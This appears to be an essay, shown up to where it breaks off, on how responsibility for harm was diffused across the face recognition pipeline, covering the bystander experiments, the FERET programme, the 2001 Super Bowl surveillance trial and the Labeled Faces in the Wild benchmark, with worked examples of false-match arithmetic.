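# How responsibility for harm was passed along the face recognition pipeline, and what this means for frontier AI

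## What diffusion of responsibility means, and how face recognition passes from hand to hand

Face recognition is a set of computer methods for judging whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border posts use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search stored photographs for a suspect. Woodrow Bledsoe made the first attempt in 1964, using a computer to look for a suspect in a book of mugshots, with funding from an undisclosed intelligence agency. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than a hundred face datasets, reports that he could process about forty pictures an hour. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. Today's systems use neural networks trained on millions of photographs, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) cites a report of a single database with 50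 billion faces.

Few of the people who built face recognition used it on anyone. Agencies paid for the research, academics devised the methods and collected the photographs, public laboratories compared the results, companies sold the software, and police officers ran the searches. This sequence of parties is the pipeline, with "upstream" meaning closer to the research and "downstream" closer to the use. When the technology contributed to a harm, such as the arrest of someone for another person's crime, each party could point to others who also had a chance to prevent it.

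One explanation of why harm went unexamined is diffusion of responsibility, in which each party feels less obliged to act because others could act too. Some hold instead that surveillance was the aim from the start, so nobody overlooked anything. Raji and Fried's history gives this view some support, since it describes government backing the technology from the beginning to enable criminal investigation and surveillance. Others hold that a method for comparing faces is neither good nor bad until somebody uses it, so only the user is responsible for any harm.

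### The 1968 experiment

The idea of diffusion comes from social psychology. In a 1964 article that got much wrong, the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and done nothing. Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy* recounts that five witnesses testified at the trial and none had seen any violence, and that in 2016 the newspaper added a note acknowledging that later reporting had called significant elements of the article into question. The story still prompted an experiment whose results do not depend on its accuracy.

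In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) seated each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with other students. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. All the other voices were tape recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Some students believed that only they had heard him, while others believed that one or four other people had heard him too. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor, and stopped the session after six minutes.

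Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out. The share was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. Every student who thought she was alone eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 women), but later research has found an effect in the same direction. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

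Darley and Latané gave three reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present. No one in particular has the duty to help, the blame for not helping is shared, and a bystander who cannot see the others can assume that somebody has already acted. Indifference was a poor explanation, since many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers thought these students were still undecided rather than set against helping. Personality tests predicted almost nothing about who would help. The students said that knowing others were listening had not affected them, but the results showed that it had. People's own accounts of why they did not act are therefore weak evidence for or against diffusion.

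A victim's chance of getting help depends on the number of bystanders as well as on how willing each one is to act. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the shares above, this formula gives the victim about an 85% chance of help before his voice cuts out, whether there are one, two or five listeners, because the lower willingness of each almost exactly offsets their greater number. But larger groups were slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a single listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. In real emergencies, help can be even more likely. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries, with about 16 bystanders each on average, and found that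 at least one person stepped in 91% of the time. Somebody was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

So this research does not show that harm goes unattended whenever many people could attend to it. Bystanders also differ from people in a research pipeline in several ways. A bystander did not cause the seizure, whereas a researcher whose photographs trained a search system has contributed to what the system does. Bystanders face the same event at the same moment, while the builder of a dataset and the detective who benefits from it may act fifteen years apart. And nothing in a pipeline is as obviously an emergency as a man choking. Fischer and colleagues found the bystander effect weaker in dangerous situations, plausibly because people quickly recognise these as emergencies, so a slow, statistical harm could produce a stronger effect than the laboratory did. That is an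 extrapolation, though, since the experimental subjects were not funders or engineers. Interviews with AI engineers are closer to this case.

There is one more difference, which I think would be the most damaging to leave out of the comparison. In the experiment, it is enough for one person to act, but one person's refusal is usually not enough in a pipeline, because if a laboratory turns down a surveillance grant, the funder can ask another.

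### Many hands

Unlike bystanders, who fail to act, the officials Thompson (1980) discussed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* each act a little. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result, which he called the problem of many hands. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In a later version of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) added that one official can be more responsible than another without anyone having to divide the damages in proportion.

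These tests apply more widely than they seem to, provided that the question is narrow enough. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) uses the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as an example. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage, but particular people may well have skipped a safety precaution while drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than people hope, because an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's exact lapse if such lapses are common enough that any competent manager would guard against them. Narrowing the question also helps with face recognition. Asking who caused mass surveillance gets no useful answer, but we can usually identify who released a particular set of photographs without asking the people in them.

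Thompson admitted that all the individual faults added together can still fall short of the harm. He proposed that after a failure, investigators should separate personal errors from structural defects, and that named overseers should then be appointed to watch the structure, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. He noted the irony that this adds still more people to the process. It also requires someone with the authority to appoint the overseers. A government can do that for its own departments, but no one has authority over the whole of a pipeline that runs through universities, companies and police forces, often in several countries.

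In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revised the list for machine learning. One of the barriers, the problem of many hands, has grown. The people who define a task pass it to others who choose and train a model, and those people often start from a pre-trained model that many other people built elsewhere.

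Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes that excuse more plausible, because a statistical method always makes some errors. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, although it has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector with a stated accuracy of 94%, whose engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as within the expected margin of error, even though someone chose to accept that margin. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies assert strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, and they invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

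Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard harm from pre-trained models as technically traceable. They point to research on algorithmic fairness, where computer scientists worked to reduce unequal error rates when they could have dismissed them as inevitable.

### An actor and a forum

Once the responsible person has been found, somebody must also be able to question them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences need not be legal, since bad publicity counts, but if no consequences are possible, the actor is merely supplying information.

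Bovens therefore denied that transparency amounts to accountability. Openness gives a forum information to work with, but it does not create the forum. This matters for academic research, which is unusually open. A paper may name its funder, describe where its photographs came from and offer the data for download, yet its authors may still have no one to whom they must justify any of it. Peer reviewers come closest, as they can ask questions and reject the paper, but a reviewer who checks only the method does not hold the authors to account for harm. Participants in Darley and Latané's experiment always had an assistant in the corridor to report to, whereas a researcher worried about a dataset may have nobody to tell.

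### What each link hands on

The pipeline has seven main links.

| Link | What it hands on |
|---|---|
| Funder | Money, and often a definition of the problem worth solving |
| Researcher | Methods, papers, code and pre-trained models |
| Dataset builder | Face images, with labels that show which ones belong to the same person |
| Benchmark operator | Scores that rank competing systems on fixed data |
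| Vendor | A working algorithm, as software or as an online service |
| Integrator | A finished product that contains other firms' algorithms |
| Deployer, such as a police force | A decision about a person |

Real chains are less orderly than this. One organisation can occupy several links, as Facebook did in 2014 when its researchers trained a system called DeepFace on four million of its own users' images. One dataset can also become another, when someone crops or relabels it and releases the result under a new name.

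Each party in the chain passes on less than it knows. Raji and Fried found that whoever creates and pays for a dataset strongly influences the task it tests, and that this purpose is explicit in some government datasets. Once a vendor offers the resulting system as an online service, any developer can build it into any product, and the vendor's marketing may be vague about where the system is meant to be used. A benchmark score is even easier to pass on, because it is a single number with no description of the people photographed or the cameras used.

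The operator of a benchmark can know a lot about errors and still leave it to others to act on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that error rates differed between demographic groups, and differed greatly from one algorithm to the next. They made the owner of a system responsible for knowing its algorithm. This is sensible advice, because only the owner knows which algorithm it runs and on whom, but it assumes that the owner has the skill to follow it.

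### How a face search works, and how it goes wrong

A modern system first finds the face in an image and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Training adjusts the network so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates, even when light, pose or age differs, and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their templates. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match.

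Kim and colleagues distinguish two tasks. Verification compares one face with one other, for example to confirm that a traveller is the person in the passport. Identification searches a collection of faces, called a gallery, for the person in a given image. If the person is assumed to be in the gallery, the search simply ranks the most similar faces. If the person might be absent, the search must be able to return no match.

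A face recognition system makes a false positive when it links images of two different people, and a false negative when it fails to link two images of the same person. In verification, the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) explains that raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so choosing a threshold means choosing which error to prefer. A false negative at a passport gate means the traveller has to try again, but a false positive in a criminal investigation can do much more harm to an uninvolved person.

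The size of the gallery changes what an error rate means. Take a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which sounds negligible, and search for someone who is not in a gallery of a million faces. The system makes a million comparisons between different people, so the expected number of false matches is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the search produces no false match at all is about 1 in 22,000. To get down to one false match per thousand such searches, the rate per comparison would have to be one in a billion. (Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so the multiplication is only a rough guide.)

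For this reason testers measure searches separately. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the gallery. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person who is not in the gallery that still return somebody above the threshold. Kim and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.13% for the best systems, on a gallery of 12.4 million people and images from visa applications and border crossings. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure how often the systems return somebody when the person is absent.

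Raji and Fried contrast two figures. NIST announced in 2018 that the failure rate had fallen to 0.2%, yet a 2019 report found that 81% of the people flagged by the London police's system were the wrong person. Part of this contrast comes from confusing such measures, since equally good software can produce both figures. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, five of them are on the watchlist, and the system wrongly flags one in every 500 of the others. It will raise about 20 false alerts and at most five correct ones, so at least 80% of its alerts are wrong. Poor street images make this worse, but even with perfect images, a low rate of false alerts can make most alerts wrong when so few passers-by are on the watchlist.

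Police searches of stored photographs often work without a threshold, the minimum score a face needs to appear in the results. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes this threshold and the number of candidates as two settings that control the candidate list, the ranked faces that a search returns. NIST (2019) calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". In investigation mode, a search for 20 candidates returns 20 even if the person is not in the gallery. All 20 are then wrong, but the list still ranks one of them first and looks the same as a list that includes the person.

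### Cause, blame and the power to prevent

Suppose an officer runs such a search for a thief whose photograph is not in the gallery, picks the face at the top of the list and arrests that person. Many people helped to cause this arrest, even the volunteers whose photographs trained the network. Without the funder, the researchers, the dataset and the vendor, the officer would have had no list.

Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, hold that blame requires a faulty action as well as a causal contribution. The officer who looked for no further evidence is an obvious candidate, and so is the vendor if it described the list as a set of matches. The volunteers are not to blame. Whether the researchers are to blame depends on evidence about what they could reasonably have foreseen and what they did about it, and their place in the chain cannot settle the question.

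The power to prevent the arrest is distributed differently again. The vendor could have made a threshold the default setting, though the system would then have missed some true matches. The police force could have forbidden arrests based on a search alone. Researchers could not have stopped this particular arrest, but by choosing a different test they might have shown later buyers how a system behaves when the person being searched for is not in the database. The law can place duties on a party that is well placed to prevent a harm, even if it has done nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best able to prevent certain harms, which means they must pay for those harms without proof of fault. Otherwise, when no one can work out which of the many parties was at fault, the person who was arrested bears the loss.

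## FERET, the US government benchmark that helped create an industry, 1993 to 2002

Woodrow Bledsoe carried out his 1960s mugshot project with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson at Panoramic Research, a company in Palo Alto. He addressed his reports to the King-Hurley Research Group. Justine Lange, who put the reports online as Bledsoe's *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (1963), cites a 1978 Washington Post article that identified King-Hurley as a CIA front. In 2014 the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any records of the work.

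For each photograph, the program had to return a short list of records that included the right person. According to History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*, success could be measured as the length of that list divided by the total number of records, so a list of 20 from 2,000 records would score 1%. A human operator first marked points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes on an electronic tablet. The computer calculated 20 distances between them, corrected for the tilt of the head, and returned the records with the most similar distances. In 1964 Bledsoe concluded that recognising people in a large sample was still "beyond the state of the art".

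His measure assumes that the right person is in the book. It gives a shorter list a better score but does not account for the other people on it, all of whom are innocent of whatever prompted the search. The US government's tests of the 1990s relied mainly on a similar measure.

### Eigenfaces

In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a method called eigenfaces, which applies a standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, to photographs of faces. The method used the whole image and did not require anyone to measure facial features by hand.

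1. Scale and align the training photographs so that the eyes are in the same place in each. A photograph of 256 by 384 pixels is then a list of 98,304 brightness values.
2. Average the photographs pixel by pixel, and subtract this average face from each of them.
3. Find the pattern of light and dark along which the faces differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. Each pattern is itself an image that looks like a blurred face, and is called an eigenface. (Mathematically, the eigenfaces are the eigenvectors of the pixels' covariance matrix, in order of their eigenvalues.)
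4. Keep only the first *k* eigenfaces, and describe every face as a mixture of them:

   *x* ≈ *m* + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ

Here *x* is the photograph, *m* the average face and *u*ᵢ an eigenface. The weight *w*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · (*x* − *m*) measures how much of that eigenface the photograph contains.
5. Compare two faces by the distance between their lists of weights, √Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ′)². A smaller distance means the faces are more alike.

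If *k* is 50, the computer compares 50 numbers instead of 98,304, which made searching a large collection practical. The weakness is that step 3 doesn't take into account which photographs show the same person, so it keeps whatever varies most, which may be the lighting. Kim and colleagues say that eigenfaces handled lighting and facial expression badly.

### Who paid, and who was photographed

Pentland's group was one of five that won contracts in 1993 to develop algorithms for FERET (Face Recognition Technology), a programme of the US Department of Defense. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) begins by stating that the technology should "assist security, intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". The department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program sponsored the work through the defence research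 agency DARPA, and the Army Research Laboratory managed it. Defence and police officials jointly judged the 24 proposals. Raji and Fried put the funding for the database at $6.5 million.

The Army researchers listed the uses they had in mind. Police could search mug books with a surveillance photograph or an artist's sketch, watch airports and border crossings for particular people, and log each appearance of a person in surveillance video. The researchers also listed civilian uses, such as cash machines and checks for people with several driving licences.

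At the time nobody could say which algorithm was best, because most researchers tested their methods on their own sets of photographs. These sets usually covered fewer than 50 people, and the lighting was often carefully controlled. FERET therefore paid for a shared database, with one part for developers and another that the government withheld for testing.

Harry Wechsler of George Mason University in Virginia directed the photography. Sessions lasted a day or two, mostly at the university and sometimes at Army sites. A photographer worked with two assistants, one of whom briefed each volunteer and collected a signed release form while the other directed the poses. The photographer took at least five views of each person, including two from the front with different expressions. Some people came back months later so that the testers could measure how the passage of time affected the algorithms'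 accuracy. Raji and Fried report that 15 sessions had produced 14,126 images of 1,199 people by July 1996.

FERET took more care over consent than many later projects that collected faces from the web. The release form stated that participation was voluntary, that identities would be kept confidential, that the university had reviewed the project, and that the pictures might appear in research reports. It also listed a telephone number at the university for questions about participants' rights. Phillips and his co-authors at first restricted the database to researchers in the United States because of legal questions about people's rights to images of their own faces.

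But the form described the work only as George Mason University's research on "automated means for face recognition". It didn't mention the Army, the counterdrug programme, or any police or intelligence uses, although the Army's report explained what the technology was for. It also didn't say that other laboratories would receive the photographs, which more than 50 researchers had by May 1996. The assistants may have told volunteers more in person.

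### Testing the rival algorithms

The first test took place in August 1994. Government officials brought each laboratory two sets of images on tape, a gallery of known people and a set of "probes" to identify. They had replaced the file names with random numbers so that no one could match faces by name. Each laboratory had three days to process the images with an official present. The official then took the results away for scoring, and the images were removed from the laboratory's computers.

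In the main test the gallery held 317 people. For each probe the algorithm returned its 50 closest matches in order, and the testers calculated the share of probes for which the right person was among the first *k* names:

score at rank *k* = *R*ₖ / |*P*|

Here |*P*| is the number of probes and *R*ₖ the number whose correct match came in the first *k* places. MIT's system put the right person first for 80% of the probes and in the top ten for about 87%. Like Bledsoe's measure, this one shows how long a list must be to contain the person sought. It left out every probe of someone not in the gallery.

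A separate false-alarm test did include people who were not in the gallery. It modelled an airport where officials look for a few suspects among many travellers, using a gallery of 25 people and 305 probes, 204 of which showed people outside the gallery. The testers measured how often an algorithm wrongly matched one of them to someone in the gallery, and how this traded off against correctly identifying people who were in it. So the people who ran FERET understood false alarms well and had a method for counting them.

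They used it less when deciding whether the technology was ready. In March 1995 MIT and the University of Southern California took a harder test, with a gallery of 831 people and no false-alarm test, meant to establish whether their algorithms were mature enough for a demonstration system. The two did almost equally well on photographs taken the same day, and both did markedly worse on photographs taken on different days. On the different-day photographs, enlarging the gallery from 100 people to 831 reduced the performance of MIT's system by more than 10%. Phillips and colleagues nevertheless judged the algorithms ready for trial in real-time systems, partly because of these results.

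The trials were proposed as a way to collect large-scale statistics, find weaknesses that laboratory work could not reveal, and show the systems to potential users.

### From laboratories to products

FERET's tests were open to outsiders. In November 1995 Joseph Atick, who headed a laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York, asked the government to test his algorithm. It performed about as well as the two algorithms from the programme, and significantly better on faces turned slightly to the side. Atick did not reveal how it worked. He was also a founder of Visionics, which sold face recognition software called FaceIt. Another company, Viisage in Massachusetts, sold systems that used eigenfaces.

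When the programme ended in 1997, most face recognition systems were prototypes in universities and research laboratories. By 2000 customers could buy them, according to the government's account of its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*, which tested commercial products using methods based on FERET's. The programme had supplied money, photographs and a common way to measure performance. MIT's group, for example, used additional FERET images to improve its algorithm, and scored substantially better on photographs taken on different days when it retook the test in 1996. This does not prove that FERET created the industry, since eigenfaces came first and some companies might have formed anyway.

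After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required another evaluation through the USA Patriot Act. P. Jonathon Phillips, lead author of the FERET report, ran it from his new post at NIST. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that 14 vendors took part. In March 2003, NIST announced that computers had become much better at recognising faces in just two years (press release reproduced in Cover Pages' *Commerce's NIST Reports Significant Advances Made in Facial Recognition Technology*, 2003).

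The photographs had also changed. Raji and Fried found that the vendor tests drew on the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applicants. These people had submitted their photographs to get a visa, unlike FERET's volunteers, who had agreed to help with face recognition research.

### The Super Bowl in Tampa

By then the technology had already had a large public trial. On 28 January 2001 cameras filmed the faces of spectators, who had not been told, as they entered Raymond James Stadium in Tampa, Florida, for the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. A computer compared the faces with the files of the Tampa police, the FBI and other agencies, according to a press report copied to the Politech mailing list.

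According to the company's announcement in Security Sales & Integration's *Viisage Face-Recognition Technology Used at Sporting Events* (2001), Viisage supplied the system to Graphco Technologies, which worked with the defence contractor Raytheon and another firm, VelTek, in cooperation with the Tampa Sports Authority. The makers lent the system to the police. Jane Castor, then a Tampa police sergeant with no direct part in the project, later said in Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans* that the decision would not have been up to the local police, because security at such an event passes to the federal level. If her recollection is right, the police who received the alerts had not chosen to have them.

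About 70,000 people entered the stadium according to Turk's talk *Is FG Enabling a Surveillance Dystopia?* (2020), or 100,000 according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Both put the number of matches at 19. Police said these were people with outstanding warrants, but Turk noted that all were petty criminals and none was arrested. Without arrests or published checks, it is hard to know how many of the 19 were correctly identified. The newspaper thought the small number probably reflected the system's poor reliability more than the crowd's honesty.

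FERET's false-alarm test had modelled this kind of use, but on a far smaller scale. It used 204 probes of strangers, so the lowest false-alarm rate it could record above zero was one in 204. At a stadium with 70,000 visitors, the same rate would produce about 340 false alarms. An algorithm could therefore make no errors in the 1994 test and still raise too many false alarms to be useful at the gates, and nobody could have known this from the test alone.

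Thomas Colatosti, the chief executive of Viisage, defended the system to a hostile audience at a privacy conference that March. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Firm Defends "Snooper Bowl" Technology* (2001), he argued that face recognition "improves personal privacy" because it can prevent identity theft and protect bank accounts. That is a reasonable argument for checking a bank customer's identity, but it has little to do with searching a crowd for criminals. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU questioned how useful the exercise had been, given that it had found only pickpockets and ticket touts.

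The organisation also asked the city which databases the police had searched and what would happen to the images, and the ACLU called for public hearings. An accountability forum would ask these questions, but they came after the game.

Tampa then accepted a free one-year trial of Visionics' software. The police began running it on 36 cameras in the entertainment district of Ybor City in June 2001 and stopped using it after two months. *ACLU Says Facial Recognition Technology Invasive, Ineffective* (Security Sales & Integration, 2002) reported that logs obtained by the ACLU showed many false matches, some between men and women, and no correct identifications. The police blamed administrative disruptions and said they intended to resume. In its own report on the trial, the ACLU stressed that it had no evidence of misuse. It was more worried that a system introduced to look for terrorists at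 one famous event was, within months, searching the streets for petty criminals and runaways.

### Whose job it was to study the effects

In his 2020 talk to a research conference on face and gesture recognition, Turk recalled that early researchers wanted to understand human perception, solve a problem that people thought computers could not solve, and satisfy their curiosity. He now believed that researchers have a special responsibility to understand what their technology may do and to communicate the possible harms along with the successes, and that "We just do research" is not a valid excuse. He asked whether the line between academic research and actual use was clear enough, and whether the conference should require authors to discuss the consequences of their work. He did not call for an end to the research, and thought that technical work, policy and regulation could together make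 a large difference.

His account complicates the view, taken in an essay on the History News Network, that surveillance was the aim from the start. The essay argues that collecting faces without consent for policing goes back to Bledsoe and earlier, and that better accuracy or oversight cannot correct it. FERET only partly fits this description. Its funder openly wanted tools for police and intelligence agencies, but the people photographed were volunteers who had signed a form. Researchers could also have been curious about faces while knowing who was paying. By 1993, Pentland and the other contractors could hardly have been unaware of the programme's explicit police purpose.

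People in the programme knew its purpose, but none of them studied what it would mean for the people the police searched for. Phillips and colleagues describe the three major tasks as developing the technology, collecting the database and testing the algorithms. None of the contracts they list covers privacy, wrongful suspicion or the effects of being watched. George Mason University's review concerned the volunteers who were photographed. Questions came up about the mix of ages, races and sexes in the database, but the researchers set them aside because, at that stage, they cared most about performance on a large number of people. Another government office may have studied these effects, but the programme's main report mentions no such work.

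The report contained one safeguard. In its "electronic mug book", the computer would show the 20 people who most resembled the suspect, and "a trained law enforcement agent" would make the final decision. This left the police to prevent mistakes. But the tests covered only the algorithms, and never measured how often an officer with such a list would choose the wrong person. The researchers left even basic measurements of human performance for later.

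Diffusion of responsibility explains the arrangements in Tampa better than it explains this gap. FERET had many contractors, but a single programme chose them, paid them and set their tests. In its first phase, it awarded five contracts for algorithms and one for photographs. It could also have paid for a study of how officers would use the results.

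## Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research test that became a sales claim, 2007 to 2019

In photo sessions like FERET's, researchers controlled the lighting, pose and background, so an algorithm could do well on their pictures and still fail on ordinary ones. By 2006, scores on some databases made this way were near the maximum, but algorithms still did badly on everyday photographs, according to *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a 2016 survey by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues.

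More elaborate sessions would not have solved this. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the 2007 report that introduced the dataset, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that staging varied photographs takes a great deal of work and that nobody knows what mix to stage. It is unclear, for example, how many people should wear sunglasses, have beards, or stand in front of a car or a basketball court. The group instead used existing photographs, taken by people who were not thinking about face recognition.

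Tamara Berg, David Forsyth and others at Berkeley had already gathered such pictures from news articles on the web and used the captions to work out who was in them. Their automatic labels were right only 77% of the time, but other researchers kept asking for the photographs, so the Massachusetts group cleaned them up. Software found the faces, and people then removed false detections and duplicates, used the captions to settle each name, and left out anyone they could not name. The resulting dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once.

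Many of the people pictured were politicians, athletes or other celebrities, and none had posed for face recognition research as FERET's volunteers had. Huang and colleagues described in detail how they cropped the images and removed duplicates, and acknowledged that few news photographs show faces from the side or in very dim light. They did not discuss consent, privacy or misuse, possibly because the technology barely worked on these pictures and a commercial product seemed remote.

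### From 70% to 99.6%

LFW tests verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of the same person and half of different people, so guessing scores about 50%. The pairs come in ten equal groups. Researchers train on nine groups, test on the tenth, repeat until each group has served as the test, and report the average accuracy. No person appears in more than one group, so the algorithm can't learn the test faces from the training groups.

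FERET had kept its test photographs secret. Huang and colleagues agreed that secrecy was the best protection against algorithms tuned to the test, but for practical reasons they published everything and relied on researchers to follow the rules. Anyone could therefore download the test, run it and announce a score.

Early systems scored between 70% and 76%. In 2011 a system passed 90% for the first time, partly because its developers had trained it on many labelled faces from outside the dataset. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) updated the original rules in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* and listed such outside data among the uses they had not foreseen.

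Facebook's DeepFace took this much further in 2014. It worked in four steps:

1. Find landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, fit a three-dimensional model of a head to them, and use it to turn the face towards the camera.
2. Train a neural network with 120 million adjustable parameters to tell apart about 4,000 Facebook users in four million of their photographs.
3. Remove the network's last layer, which names those users. The layer before it turns any face, including a stranger's, into a template of 4,096 numbers.
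4. Compare the templates of two faces, and combine the results of several such networks.

DeepFace scored 97.35%, and Taigman et al. (2014) reported that it made over a quarter fewer errors than the previous best system. Learned-Miller and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the network's design and the size of its training set, rather than to the three-dimensional model. A year later Google's FaceNet, trained on 260 million images, scored 99.63%. It got 22 of the 6,000 pairs wrong, but five of those pairs were mislabeled in the dataset.

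Both companies' systems were by then close to the human scores that researchers used as a target. People scored 99.2% on the full photographs and 97.53% when they saw only a tight crop of the face. They still scored 94.27% when the face was hidden and they saw only the hair, body and background. People had an unfair advantage because they already knew many of the celebrities. Even so, many pairs must have been easy, because the creators had chosen the pairs of different people at random, and two random people often differ in age, sex or hair colour.

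### Larger datasets and less consent

DeepFace convinced researchers that they needed far more photographs. Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019 and divided the history of the field into four periods, with LFW opening the third and DeepFace the fourth. (Their counts for the separate periods add up to only 120.)

| Period | Datasets | Average number of images | Typical sources | Consent |
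|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | Photo sessions | Often recorded |
| 1996 to 2006 | 37 | 11,250 | Photo sessions, some official records | Often recorded for volunteers |
| 2007 to 2013 | 33 | 46,308 | Web searches, photo and video sites, some surveillance cameras | Often missing |
| 2014 to 2019 | 45 | 2,620,489 | The web, on a much larger scale | Rarely practical to obtain |

A few very large collections raise the last average, with one dataset of 50 million images accounting for about two-fifths of it. The trend is still clear, and cost partly explains it. A photo session requires a photographer, a room and willing people, while a program can download a million faces without any of them. Researchers can easily ask people at a photo session for a signature, but they never meet the people whose photos they download.

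Raji and Fried say that LFW inspired many of the web datasets that followed. Some of their builders tried to limit the intrusion, for example by using only photos of celebrities, sharing links instead of image files, or requiring users to apply for access. Others made it worse, including the builders of LfW+, who searched Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to add young people to LFW's mostly adult faces. Raji and Fried note that datasets of children rarely involve even the parents' consent.

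Government agencies were using people's faces without asking them before the web made this normal for university researchers. The 2007 report's list of existing databases, for example, includes a NIST collection from 1994 with police mugshots of 1,573 people.

### What 3,000 pairs can't measure

Searching a large gallery requires a very low false match rate, and LFW, like FERET's false-alarm test, is too small to measure one. LFW has 3,000 pairs of different people, so the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is one in 3,000. At that rate, a search of a million faces would produce more than 300 false matches.

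A perfect score doesn't help much. Suppose algorithm A wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and algorithm B one in a million. If the pairs are independent, the chance that A makes no false match in the whole test is

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

For B the chance is 99.7%. So most of the time both algorithms get through this half of the test without a mistake, and their scores on it are the same. But when searching a gallery of a million faces for someone who isn't in it, A returns about 100 false matches and B returns about one.

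By the same formula, an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 has a 5% chance of making no false match in 3,000 pairs. A perfect result on those pairs therefore shows, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the false match rate is below about one in 1,000. A rate near that limit could still produce about a thousand false matches in a search of a million faces. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million pairs without a false match.

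Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, false matches and missed matches. On a 2014 web page, *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition*, Liao warned that a system with 97% accuracy might still accept 3% of the pairs that show different people. A higher threshold would reduce those false matches, but the accuracy score doesn't show how many true matches it would also reject.

LFW's creators made a similar point in their 2016 survey. Learned-Miller and colleagues imagined a security system for an office building with 901 people on file, using software that is 99% accurate at verification. When one of these people arrives, the software should match the right record, but it will also match about nine of the other 900. It must then choose among ten faces that resemble the visitor. They wrote that choosing correctly half the time would be impressive, but the system would still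 identify only half of the visitors. With 9,901 people on file, it would have to choose among about 100 faces.

Better tests were available. Liao's page offered one that used the same LFW photographs but compared far more of them, giving about 47 million comparisons between different people in each trial. Because the same faces recur, these comparisons are not independent and provide less information than 47 million separate pairs would. The test also included searches for people who might not be in the gallery, as did IJB-A, a benchmark backed by the research agency of the US intelligence services. In another test, MegaFace, several algorithms that had done well on LFW quickly got worse as researchers added up to a million extra faces.

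### The companies arrive

The creators kept a public results page that listed algorithms and their scores, grouped by the kind of training data they had used. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) used archived copies of the page to estimate when each result appeared. Three of the 38 results added before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

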